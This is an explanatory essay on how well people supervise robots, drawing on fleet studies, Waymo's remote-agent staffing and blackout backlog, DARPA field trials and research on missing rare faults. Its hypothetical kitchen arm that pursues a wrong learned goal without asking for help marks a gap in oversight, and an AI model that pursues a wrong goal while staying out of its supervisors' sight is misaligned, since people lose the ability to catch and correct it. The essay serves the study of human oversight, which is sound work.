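People watching several robots miss many faults, even obvious ones. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues had 39 people watch videos from either four or nine mobile robots and report any that stopped, drove in circles or kept turning from side to side (*On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*). Each fault lasted at least 20 seconds. Most people with four robots caught more than 70% of the faults, while people with nine caught fewer and took much longer to report them.

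In some sessions, the software interrupted participants with questions about a possibly faulty robot or with an unrelated message to retype. Neither interruption significantly affected how many faults they reported or how quickly. Both raised their workload, and the message raised it more. But if a fault began during an interruption, Dahiya and colleagues started the clock only when the person returned to watching, so the response times leave out the most direct delay an interruption causes. The robots were also faulty almost 30% of the time, so participants had a constant reason to look, which someone supervising a reliable robot would not have.

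### Several requests at once

When robots ask for help, interface design affects how many requests a person can handle. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated self-driving cars past roadworks. One to four cars asked for help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. They drew the route with the mouse, placed waypoints or chose from routes the software suggested.

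| Way of giving the route | Fewest inputs per car at the default zoom | Workload (NASA-TLX, 20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 10 | 9.7 |
| Placing waypoints | 7 | 8.0 |
| Choosing a suggestion | 3 | 6.1 |

Average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. People also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer, especially when they had to draw the routes. Eye tracking showed they rarely looked at the list of waiting cars. The participants were inexperienced, but their task was easier than real agents' work in one respect, because Colley and colleagues left out signal delays.

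Choosing a suggestion shortens the interaction time and so raises the fan-out, but it works only if one of the suggestions is right. A kitchen arm that has mistaken the phone for a plate could offer three good routes to the phone, and a supervisor with three other robots waiting might pick the shortest.

A better overview of the fleet doesn't remove the limit either. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots wore a headset that showed a miniature 3D model of a city centre, with every drone and its planned path. They supervised simulated building inspections in seven-minute sessions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each session three times to ask which drones had stopped, why, and what would happen next.

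| Drones | Awareness of the drones' status (0–1) | Workload (1–10) | Inspection points covered per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

With only six pilots, small differences mean little. But between 5 and 10 drones, the pilots' awareness fell by about a quarter while each drone covered almost as much as before, so output alone may be a poor measure of oversight. Output per drone dropped at 15 drones, perhaps partly because they were running out of work, since together they covered about 482 of the 532 points.

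With 15 drones, the pilots mostly stopped following individual drones and responded to alerts instead. This worked because the simulated emergencies, such as a lost GPS signal or a near collision, triggered alerts. A drone that flew normally but inspected the wrong building would not have triggered one. Most of the professional pilots considered five drones realistic, and one said of 15, "I only do in a simulator". Two wanted to direct drones in groups, as supervisors did in swarm trials for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

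### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Companies that run large fleets do not have people watch the robots continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents do not monitor particular vehicles. They answer questions sent by the cars, and some also deal with collisions and emergency services.

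The figure of 43 also includes parked cars. Waymo's vehicles drive over four million miles a week. If they average 20 miles per hour, about 1,200 are moving at any moment, or 17 per agent.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes. Since the companies keep the first figure secret, any calculation has to assume it. Suppose each of the 3,000 vehicles asks once an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds:

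requests = 3,000 / 60 = 50 a minute

capacity = 70 × 2 = 140 a minute

On average, 25 of the 70 agents are then busy. If each agent had their own 43 cars, a car would find its agent busy 36% of the time, and the average wait would be about 17 seconds. When the agents share all the requests, a car almost never has to wait, because all 70 agents are extremely unlikely to be busy at once. This holds as long as the cars run into trouble independently of one another.

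Now suppose something confuses 1,000 of the cars at once, and each asks for help every five minutes. This adds 200 requests a minute, for a total of 250. The company would need 125 agents to keep up. With 70, the queue initially grows by 110 requests a minute.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. After handling the ordinary requests, the agents can answer 90 of the extra ones a minute. Each of the 1,000 cars therefore gets an answer about every 11 minutes and spends about six of those minutes waiting for it. Cars that wait in a traffic lane block everyone behind them, including other cars from the same fleet.

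### The blackout in San Francisco

Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

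Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but its figure of 7,000 crossings suggests that the timing of requests was more of a problem than their total number. Even if every crossing had led to a 30-second request, 70 agents could have answered them all in 50 minutes. Either the requests came in bursts, they took much longer than 30 seconds, or fewer agents were available. The 7,000 also covers only successful crossings and leaves out cars that were stuck.

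The order in which agents answer requests can make a backlog worse. If they answer in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front of it gets an answer. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* lists the order of answers as one of several possible explanations for the jams during the blackout, along with lost wireless connections and cars that rejected the agents' advice. Pictures from the blackout showed Waymo cars blocking one another. Smith had also noticed that other companies in the industry lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many.

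Waymo's remedy is to tell the cars about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Fewer requests would prevent such a backlog but would also remove a human check at junctions where a car is unsure. That check is imperfect, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed, but without it the car has to rely on its own judgement.

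The blackout matters for learned goals because robots in a fleet usually run the same policy. If an unfamiliar situation leads one of them to pursue the wrong goal, it will probably do the same to many others. Suppose a manufacturer's update makes its kitchen arms reach for whatever lies at the left edge of the table. Hundreds of arms could then go wrong on the same evening, and a staffing plan based on one error per 1,000 plates would be useless. The cars in San Francisco sent requests for help, so Waymo could see a backlog. Arms that had high confidence in the wrong goal would send no requests to alert the agents.

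### Delivery robots in Seoul

In December 2026, several news reports described delivery robots in Seoul that rarely need help. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, cites an announcement by Woowa Brothers, the company that runs the robots, not a study. The headline is misleading, because the robots covered 99.2% of their distance without help, not 99.2% of their journeys. If a robot needs help for ten metres of a two-kilometre trip, it covers 99.5% of the distance alone, but the journey still required help.

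More than 20 robots together travel over 7,000 kilometres a month, so people intervene for roughly 56 of those kilometres. If a typical intervention covered 50 metres, people would intervene about 1,100 times a month, or two to three times an hour over the robots' 14-hour working day. The company does not publish the actual number of interventions.

Woowa Brothers also announced that one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots. 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*, adds that an operator had to watch two or three robots continuously when the service began in February 2025, and that the number had passed ten by April 2026. But most of the robots are probably standing still at any given time. The fleet covers about 17 kilometres per working hour, so at a walking pace of five kilometres an hour, only three or four would be moving on average.

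Part of the increase comes from robots needing less help. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original level, and under the fan-out formula that would produce a rise about as large as the one the company reports. But Lee also writes that the monitoring system now gives operators a task only when a robot needs intervention, so they no longer watch every robot. The figures for 2025 and 2026 therefore describe two different kinds of oversight. If a robot drove smoothly to the wrong building, the operator might not hear of it until the customer complained, and the whole trip would count as distance covered without help.

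A ratio of robots to remote operators can also leave out other people who keep the robots going. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports from fieldwork that human field operators followed delivery robots that seemed to be on their own, an arrangement it calls "staged autonomy". Shop staff also had to load the robots, confirm deliveries and sort out problems in separate apps, and one employee working alone at the counter could not keep up.

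## What field trials found about supervisors

The final events of three DARPA programmes, held in 2015 and 2021, give better evidence of what supervisors do when the work gets difficult than delivery companies' figures, which show only how rarely people step in. Robots at these events worked in a mock disaster site, underground and in a mock town. Engineers had written the robots' goals, so the results apply to learned goals only by analogy.

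### Operator errors at the Robotics Challenge

In June 2015, 23 teams competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals. Each team had one hour to get its robot through eight tasks, such as driving a car, opening a door and turning a valve. A person could do all eight in under five minutes, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), which describes the work of the runner-up, IHMC. The operators sat in a control room away from the course. DARPA deliberately restricted the data link, so for part of each run the operators received new camera images only occasionally.

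*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared the teams' methods of control with their attempts, times and critical incidents. Boston Engineering (2022), which led the research, gives many of the figures in its report on the 20 teams that agreed to take part.

Most teams divided the work between operator and robot in a similar way. To turn the valve, an operator placed a virtual valve over the matching shape in the robot's 3D scan, and the robot planned how to reach and turn it. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) reports that locating objects was typically the operator's only job if everything went to plan. When it didn't, operators mostly corrected movements. On a path of tilted cinder blocks, every team in the study adjusted the robot's footsteps one by one,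 and the crossing took 7 minutes 40 seconds on average.

The amount of autonomy a team used had little to do with its success. Previewing a movement in simulation before the robot carried it out seemed to help more. Well-trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. A preview shows the supervisor what the robot is about to do while there is still time to object. There were few teams, however, so other differences between them could explain part of the advantage.

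The displays were sometimes wrong. When the connection was poor, operators worked from an old scan, and some robots made the motions of grasping the valve when it was beside the hand. One team's screen still showed a virtual valve after the robot had moved on to other tasks. The operators knew the course well, so the leftover image was only a minor distraction, but Boston Engineering points out that it could be a serious problem in an unfamiliar place.

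Operators also made mistakes. Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams to report what had gone wrong, and found that each of the top six had made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes one team's second run, in which an operator triggered the wrong motion. The interface had no protection against dangerous commands. In the same run, the robot got caught on debris, a situation the operators had never practised, and its motors overheated while they tried to free it.

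Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the main problem and left believing that the operators were. The reports were voluntary and do not give the operators' error rate per command, so they can't establish which was the main problem. The robot's build also mattered. Robots with a stable stance, such as those on wheels or tracks, never fell while handling objects, whereas the others fell in 6.7% of attempts.

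### Stopping the robot to gain time

Atkeson and colleagues' two-legged robot had software that estimated when the robot was about to push itself over, for example by pressing too hard with a drill. The software then froze the robot, which gave the operator enough time to step in. This prevented several falls during practice and in the competition, and supports the advice to stop a robot first and correct it afterwards.

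Stopping isn't always safe for a walking robot, however. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes timed trials of a humanoid for dealing with improvised bombs. One of the robot's falls happened because its walk was cut short after it had hit a bumper and paused.

Pauses also take up a lot of time. In its best run, Valkyrie stood still for 13 minutes and 14 seconds, half of the total, waiting for its operator. IHMC had the same problem in 2015 because its robot relied on people to locate objects, and they had to wait for the connection to return. By 2026, IHMC's newer humanoid could go through doors and sort objects at several stations in tens of seconds, and its operator could leave it alone for much of that time. This speed also gives a supervisor less time to notice a mistake.

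### One supervisor underground

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a single operator supervised a team of robots that searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. The final took place in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, where DARPA had hidden 40 objects, such as helmets, backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. Teams had an hour and scored a point for each object they identified correctly and located to within five metres. Each team could submit only 45 reports, so it could make at most five incorrect ones and still score all 40 points.

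*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes the CSIRO Data61 team from Australia, which tied for the top score and came second on a tie-break. Its robots divided the exploration among themselves, and the operator could mark an area as a priority or assign a task directly. The operator therefore corrected routes and task assignments more than individual movements.

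Much of the operator's remaining work was checking what the robots had found. The team had set the robots' learned object detector to accept many false alarms so that it would miss fewer objects. Software on the robots then cut down the number of candidates, which would otherwise have overwhelmed the operator. The operator compared each remaining picture with its position on the map and submitted the report if the two agreed.

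This is direct evidence of people overseeing something a robot has learned, but the task is easier than judging a learned goal. Supervisors can look at a picture of a helmet when they have time, whereas they would have to judge an arm's goal while it is already reaching for the phone.

### The same search with and without an operator

Robinson and colleagues then tested how much the operator contributed. They ran 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course in Brisbane with three or four robots and 16 hidden objects. The two operators had each done about 100 earlier runs. The operators could intervene however they liked in half the missions, but in the other half they could only start the robots and confirm the reports.

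| Pair of missions | Objects found with interventions | Objects found without |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |

The teams found 90 of 96 objects with interventions. The mission counts add up to 79 without interventions, but Robinson and colleagues report 81, which seems to include two objects that came in after time had run out.

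Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions on the second course, where a new obstacle had created a narrow gap. In the mission without interventions, a robot got through the gap but then didn't generate a task to continue, so part of the course remained unexplored. The operator said afterwards that driving the robot a little further, or placing a couple of waypoints, would probably have been enough. In four of the six pairs, the operator's interventions made a difference of at most one object.

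The operators helped most when a robot was stuck, which a supervisor can see from the map. They also sent robots to promising areas sooner and kept them off ground where they might fall. They drove robots by remote control for an average of only about two minutes per mission.

Operators who were busy directing robots had less time for the reports. One operator said that after picking up the joystick, "you can't do anything else". When operators could intervene, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it. Without interventions, these steps took 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds. The mission without interventions always came second on the same course, so familiarity with the objects may explain part of the difference. Operators also rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher when they could intervene.

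Some interventions did harm. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the robots and took over, which made the robots roll over and damaged them. Although this harm was recalled rather than measured, it shows that a takeover can be worse than the behaviour it replaces. Operators' moods, as well as the robots' behaviour, could affect the decision to intervene. An operator who was in a bad mood one day felt more inclined to step in.

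After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. That may have been reasonable on these courses, where the robots usually did well, but automation complacency can also begin this way.

### What experienced operators could not see

Even after 100 runs, the operators sometimes misread the robots. One operator expected the robots to run out of time because of the paths they had chosen, and was surprised when they covered the course quickly. An operator also had no direct way of knowing that a robot's motor had failed, and found out only by checking the robot and seeing that it had not moved.

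The robots came closest to having a wrong goal in large open spaces. They looked for frontiers, the boundaries between explored and unexplored ground, and outdoors they sometimes got stuck trying to explore enormous ones that were of no use to the search. They were following their exploration rule but not doing what the operator wanted. The operator could explain the behaviour because he knew the rule, whereas the owner of a kitchen robot that goes for the left edge of the table has no such rule to consult.

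The operators' calm also depended on the safety observer who followed each robot with an emergency stop. One operator said of the observers, "I can offload that worry to them." As with delivery robots, the ratio of operators to robots does not include these observers.

These operators' experience limits how far the results apply to ordinary owners. Jiang and colleagues studied expertise using a simulator that ran the CSIRO team's software, with maps based on the team's missions. Novices intervened earlier, while more experienced people gave the robot more time to resolve problems itself, so an untrained person in Brisbane might have interrupted robots that needed no help.

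### One commander and 100 vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested swarms of small drones and ground robots at US military training sites, ending with an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm. The vehicles had to search a mock town for coded tags that stood for things such as explosives, hostile fighters and civilians.

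The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a 3D model, and could not see the real vehicles. To inspect a building, the commander selected it and chose a tactic called "Surveil". A program then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. Fresh drones could automatically replace those with low batteries. The team had also prepared a mission plan in several phases, which the commander could start as a whole or in parts. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

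The commander therefore mostly changed which group did which task. This is why one person can supervise so many more robots than the usual fan-out of a few per person, which assumes each robot needs individual attention.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from five components. They derived the cognitive, speech, auditory and physical components from recorded measurements, and the visual component from a model. The commanders also reported every ten minutes how stressed or tired they were. The estimates indicated overload in 3.2% of 12,181 readings. Adams said periods of overload were frequent but lasted "just for a few minutes at a time", according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

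A few minutes matter little if the vehicles can carry on safely, but a lot if the supervisor has to catch a mistake within seconds. A kitchen arm that spends seven seconds on each plate would handle about 25 plates in three minutes. The 3.2% also depends on the algorithm's threshold for overload.

Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, and their results support the claim that a trained person can give tasks to 100 vehicles and complete a mission. It is a separate question, as with the drone pilots in *FleetScape*, whether that person would notice one vehicle inspecting the wrong building. The interface announced failed tactics aloud, for example "Surveil failed", but it might not have announced this kind of error.

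Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the work among more people, in five roles. The commander followed the situation but did not direct the swarm, while an operator turned the mission plan into tactics. A separate "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the individual vehicles, and could investigate errors or command a single vehicle when the operator asked. A field operations officer and support staff handled the remaining tasks.

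### How far the analogy holds

The supervisors in these trials knew the rules their robots followed, and had often chosen the target themselves. An operator who moved the virtual valve could count on the robot to aim for the new position, because engineers had written the software to use it. The software was also written to use a priority area on a map or a tactic for a swarm. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether a person can read a goal from a VLA's activations, or change it by editing a reasoning trace that may not affect the policy's actions.

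The findings about human difficulties apply better to robots with learned goals. Operators pressed the wrong button, trusted an outdated display, missed a failed motor and fell behind on one task while dealing with another. None of these problems depended on the robot having a learned goal, so a supervisor who also has to work out what the robot is trying to do will probably face all of them and have less attention to spare.

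The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect. A VLA that can handle its own grasps and footsteps spares the operator much of the detailed work that took so long in 2015, and giving a spoken instruction is easier than placing a virtual valve. But the older robots' slowness also helped their supervisors. At the Robotics Challenge, moving a plug from one socket to another took more than 11 minutes on average, which gave people time to stop and think, while the kitchen arm's supervisor has 5.5 seconds.

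The trials also measured the wrong things for judging how well people oversee a robot's goals. Objects found, tasks completed and hours of low workload show how well a person and a robot perform together. Records of interventions, such as those behind the figures from Seoul, show when someone stepped in. To find out how well people catch wrong goals at work, researchers would also have to review the recordings and count the times when someone should have stepped in and nobody did.

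## Why laboratory tests of oversight interfaces predict poorly

Most evidence on oversight interfaces comes from laboratory experiments because nobody counts the wrong goals that supervisors overlook at work. Researchers can count them in a laboratory because they decide when the robot goes wrong. Their evidence is useful only if people behave the same way at work. Few researchers have tried the same interface or measure in both settings, and the results are mixed.

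### The same software on a simulated and a real robot

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested software that helps decide when a robot should drive itself. An operator could steer the robot with a joypad or let it find its own way to a destination. In one version only the operator could switch between these modes, while in the other the software also switched when the robot made much less progress than an expert planner would have made. Sixteen people tried the software on a simulated robot, and twelve on a real one that searched a university building for toy animals standing in for disaster victims.

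| Average per run | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time, only the person switches | 419 s | 328 s |
| Time, the software switches too | 374 s | 350 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), only the person switches | 43.6 | 25.9 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), the software switches too | 33.2 | 29.9 |

In simulation, the software saved 44 seconds and lowered workload, and both differences were statistically significant. With the real robot, people did slightly worse with the software on both measures, though these differences could be due to chance. The benefit in simulation may also be inflated, because the same participants had done the version without the software seven months earlier and could have improved with practice.

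Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict over control between the operators and the software. The software was designed on the assumption that the operator wanted to follow the planned path to the middle of each office. But some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or had to manoeuvre through a doorway narrowed by a box. The software registered this as poor performance and switched the robot to driving itself, and the operators switched it back. In the simulation, people had little reason to leave the path, so the assumption about their goal was nearly always right.

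Operators who could switch modes themselves finished the real course in 328 seconds, compared with 366 for those who could only steer. This one result did agree with the team's earlier experiment.

Simulation also predicted one of Jiang and colleagues' results well. They tested their learned help requests on simulated supervisors, modelled on 27 real people, before trying them on a four-legged robot. The robot explored 14% more ground with the learned requests than with the simple alert rule, both with simulated novices and with 20 real people. But the learned requests shortened recovery by 59% in the simulation and by only 21% with real people, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulated supervisors responded to every alert immediately, while the real ones were often busy checking labels.

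### Takeovers in simulators and on the road

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, asked drivers to take back control of an automated car whenever a recorded voice requested it. The median response took 4.56 seconds for 26 people in a simulator and 3.08 seconds for 12 people in a Tesla on an English motorway. A designer who relied on the simulator would have allowed drivers too much time. The drivers on the road may have been quicker because the danger was real, but they also had extra training and could use a pedal or a stalk by the wheel instead of a touchscreen.

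Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators have relative but not absolute validity, meaning that a simulator can show which of two conditions is slower, but not how many seconds either will take on the road. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times. However, they first sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest, and any two lists sorted that way tend to correlate strongly. This correlation shows that the times were spread out similarly, but not that the better of two interfaces in the simulator will also be better on the road.

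The study has one ranking for both settings, and the order reversed between them. In the simulator, people handed control to the car faster than they took it back (4.20 seconds compared with 4.56). On the road, they were slightly slower at handing it over (3.18 seconds compared with 3.08). The gap on the road is small, and Eriksson and colleagues did not test whether the reversal was more than chance.

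Simulators may also exaggerate how badly people drive just after a takeover. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while a hidden driver in the back seat imitated automation, then took over and steered between cones on a test track. Nobody crashed, and participants began to steer at about the same time as after driving manually, or sooner. Earlier simulator studies had found larger effects, but most used higher speeds. Participants here were also asked to take over 5 to 7 seconds before they could see the cones, so the real car may not explain the difference.

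In all these driving experiments, something told people when to act. According to de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, 93% of the takeover times in a review of 129 studies followed a request. Yet people, not the system, initiated three quarters of about 160,000 recorded disengagements of self-driving test vehicles. Wang and Zhou found a similar pattern in ordinary cars with driving assistance, where 65.6% of takeovers by braking or steering began before the assistance switched off. An experiment that starts with an alert leaves out most of the time a person needs to notice a fault.

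De Winter and colleagues suspect that researchers keep using such experiments partly for convenience. A limit of five to seven seconds gives participants an exciting task they can usually manage. With less time, some would crash and leave unusable data, and with more, response times would vary too widely. De Winter and colleagues add that they once did this kind of research enthusiastically themselves.

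### People who already know the goal

The operators in the university building confused the software by pursuing goals of their own. Experiments on correcting robots usually prevent this by assigning participants a goal because, as Li and colleagues explain, researchers can't measure what people privately want. A robot's owner, however, has no assigned goal and may not have thought about whether the cast-iron pan belongs in the sink until the arm picks it up.

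Li and colleagues' robots also started towards the wrong container in every attempt, so participants only had to decide how to correct them, not whether they needed correcting.

### Faults that come every minute

Takeover tests also present many faults in a short time. Eriksson and colleagues issued a request every 30 to 45 seconds, and half of these were requests to take back control. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. By contrast, a kitchen arm that pursues the wrong goal with one plate in 1,000 would do so about once every two hours of continuous work.

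People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. When the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Professionals, too, can miss more in daily work than in a test session. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, who slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. The session differed from daily work in more than the share of cases with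 cancer, but the images were identical, so the cancers can't have been harder to see in the clinic. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

One type of fault can be much rarer than faults in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game about airport baggage screening. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A robot arm in a kitchen might fumble every evening but reach for the wrong object only twice a year. Its owner could become good at catching fumbles and still not notice when the robot is pursuing the wrong goal.

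These percentages don't transfer directly to robots. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on, whereas experiments on vigilance use signals that soon disappear. A robot's reaching motion is more like those signals, since someone who looks away for two seconds may miss the evidence altogether. Rare faults could therefore be even harder to catch in a robot than rare targets were in the image searches.

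### How a detection rate can mislead

Signal detection theory explains how the same person can catch most faults in a test and miss many of them at work. Each time the arm reaches for something, the supervisor forms an impression of how wrong the movement looks. For sound movements, this impression varies around 0. For faulty ones, it varies by the same amount around a higher value, d′, measured in standard deviations. This distance is the person's sensitivity, or how well they can tell faulty movements from sound ones. Their criterion, k, is how wrong a movement has to look before they stop the arm. Then

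share of faults caught = Φ(d′ − k)

share of sound movements stopped = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A clearer display can raise sensitivity. Being more cautious only lowers the criterion, so the person catches more faults but also stops more sound movements.

Suppose the supervisor's sensitivity is 3. In a test where half the plates go wrong, a criterion of 1.5 gives the fewest errors, and the supervisor catches 93% of faults. When only 1% of plates go wrong, most stops at that criterion would be unnecessary, so the supervisor starts to wait for stronger evidence. By the time the criterion has risen to 2.48, they miss 30% of faults, the same rate as in Wolfe's experiment.

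| Plates that go wrong | Criterion | Faults missed | Sound movements stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, fewest errors | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 1%, misses as in Wolfe's experiment | 2.48 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 1%, fewest errors | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |

The supervisor's eyesight and the display are the same in all three rows. A manufacturer could advertise the 93% from its test, but its customers are unlikely to reach that rate at home.

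Raising the criterion makes sense if all errors are equally bad. Over 10,000 plates, 100 of them faulty, a criterion of 1.5 leads to 7 missed faults and about 660 needless stops, while a criterion of 2.48 leads to 30 and about 66. But a ruined phone is much worse than a needless stop. If p is the share of plates that go wrong, the criterion with the lowest total cost is

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless stop)/(cost of a miss)]

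If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless stop and 1% of plates go wrong, the best criterion is again 1.5. People probably don't adjust their criterion that far. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but the targets' frequency affected their search more than the rewards did.

Evidence from other tasks supports a moving criterion. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, but only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower criterion would.

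The criterion is probably only part of the explanation. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. If mind wandering is the main cause, some supervisors miss rare faults because they have stopped taking in what they see, which lowers their sensitivity. Telling them to be more cautious would then help less than shorter shifts or an alert.

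Adding more supervisors helps only if the rule for combining their judgements is right. In the labelling study, pooling more people's judgements reduced most errors, but it did not reduce misses in a condition where individuals missed more than half of the rare targets. Letting any one of several supervisors stop the robot would be safer than requiring a majority.

### Short sessions, new users and harmless crashes

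De Winter and colleagues calculated that participants in takeover experiments drove for a median of 36 minutes, including practice. In Mackworth's vigilance test, people missed more signals in the second half hour than in the first, so many driving experiments end at about the point where attention would start to decline. Pipkorn and colleagues compared a short period of automation with a long one, but the long one lasted only 14 minutes.

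Participants' inexperience can bias results in the opposite direction. Chiou and colleagues gave people 20 to 30 minutes of training, whereas someone who supervises robots for a living learns to recognize the robots' usual faults. A short test with beginners can therefore underestimate skill and overestimate attention. Since nobody knows how large either error is for a given robot, designers can't adjust the laboratory result by a fixed amount.

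Mistakes in an experiment also have little consequence for participants. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of takeover requests, crashing did not really affect the driver. The paper describes another limitation as more important: participants knew they would have to take over, so their reaction times may have been shorter than on a real road.

Higher stakes don't guarantee better detection. The radiologists in *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* missed more cancers in the clinic, where a miss could be fatal, than in the review session. Real danger may have made the drivers on the motorway respond faster, but a voice had told them to act. Danger may help much less when someone has no reason to think anything is wrong.

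### Faults that overlap and scores that can't rise

Experimenters usually introduce one fault at a time, which makes the results easy to interpret, but in real workplaces faults overlap. The real building in the study by Chiou and colleagues had a box missing from the robot's map, shiny surfaces that disturbed its laser, and an office with a weak wireless signal. Testing one request at a time would also not have revealed the missed requests that Colley and colleagues found when several cars requested help at once.

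A robot's high success rate can also hide an interface's effect. If a robot already completes 97% of its tasks in a benchmark, as DeepThinkVLA did with the right instruction, even a perfect supervisor can add only three percentage points, which a small trial could easily miss. The benchmark would also provide little evidence of how well people supervise the robot on unfamiliar tasks, where it goes wrong more often.

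### Questionnaires and proxy tasks

Many studies ask people how much they trust the interface, or give them a proxy task (an easier substitute for the real one), instead of measuring detection or correction. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both methods in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Participants saw an AI system's judgements about the fat content of meals, with different kinds of explanation. In the proxy task, they predicted what the system would decide. In the actual task, they made the decision themselves with the system's help.

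Neither the results of the proxy task nor people's ratings of trust and preference predicted how well they performed on the actual task. The task did not involve robots, but robotics researchers often use similar measures. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested legible motion by pausing the dot and asking people which target the program had inferred. Participants therefore knew when to look and what to look for, whereas an owner who is cooking dinner gets no such cues.

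Questionnaires can also miss differences in behaviour. Drivers in the study by Eriksson and colleagues took about 1.5 seconds longer to resume control in the simulator than on the road, yet their workload ratings did not differ significantly. In the kitchen, 1.5 seconds is more than a quarter of the time available to save the phone.

### A test that would predict better

*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard procedure for driving simulators, with 12 scenarios in which a driver must take over from the automation. The scenarios cover perceiving the situation, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. But the driver has to take over repeatedly during a single drive, so faults are frequent, and because the driver takes over, there is no need to test whether the automation responds to a correction.

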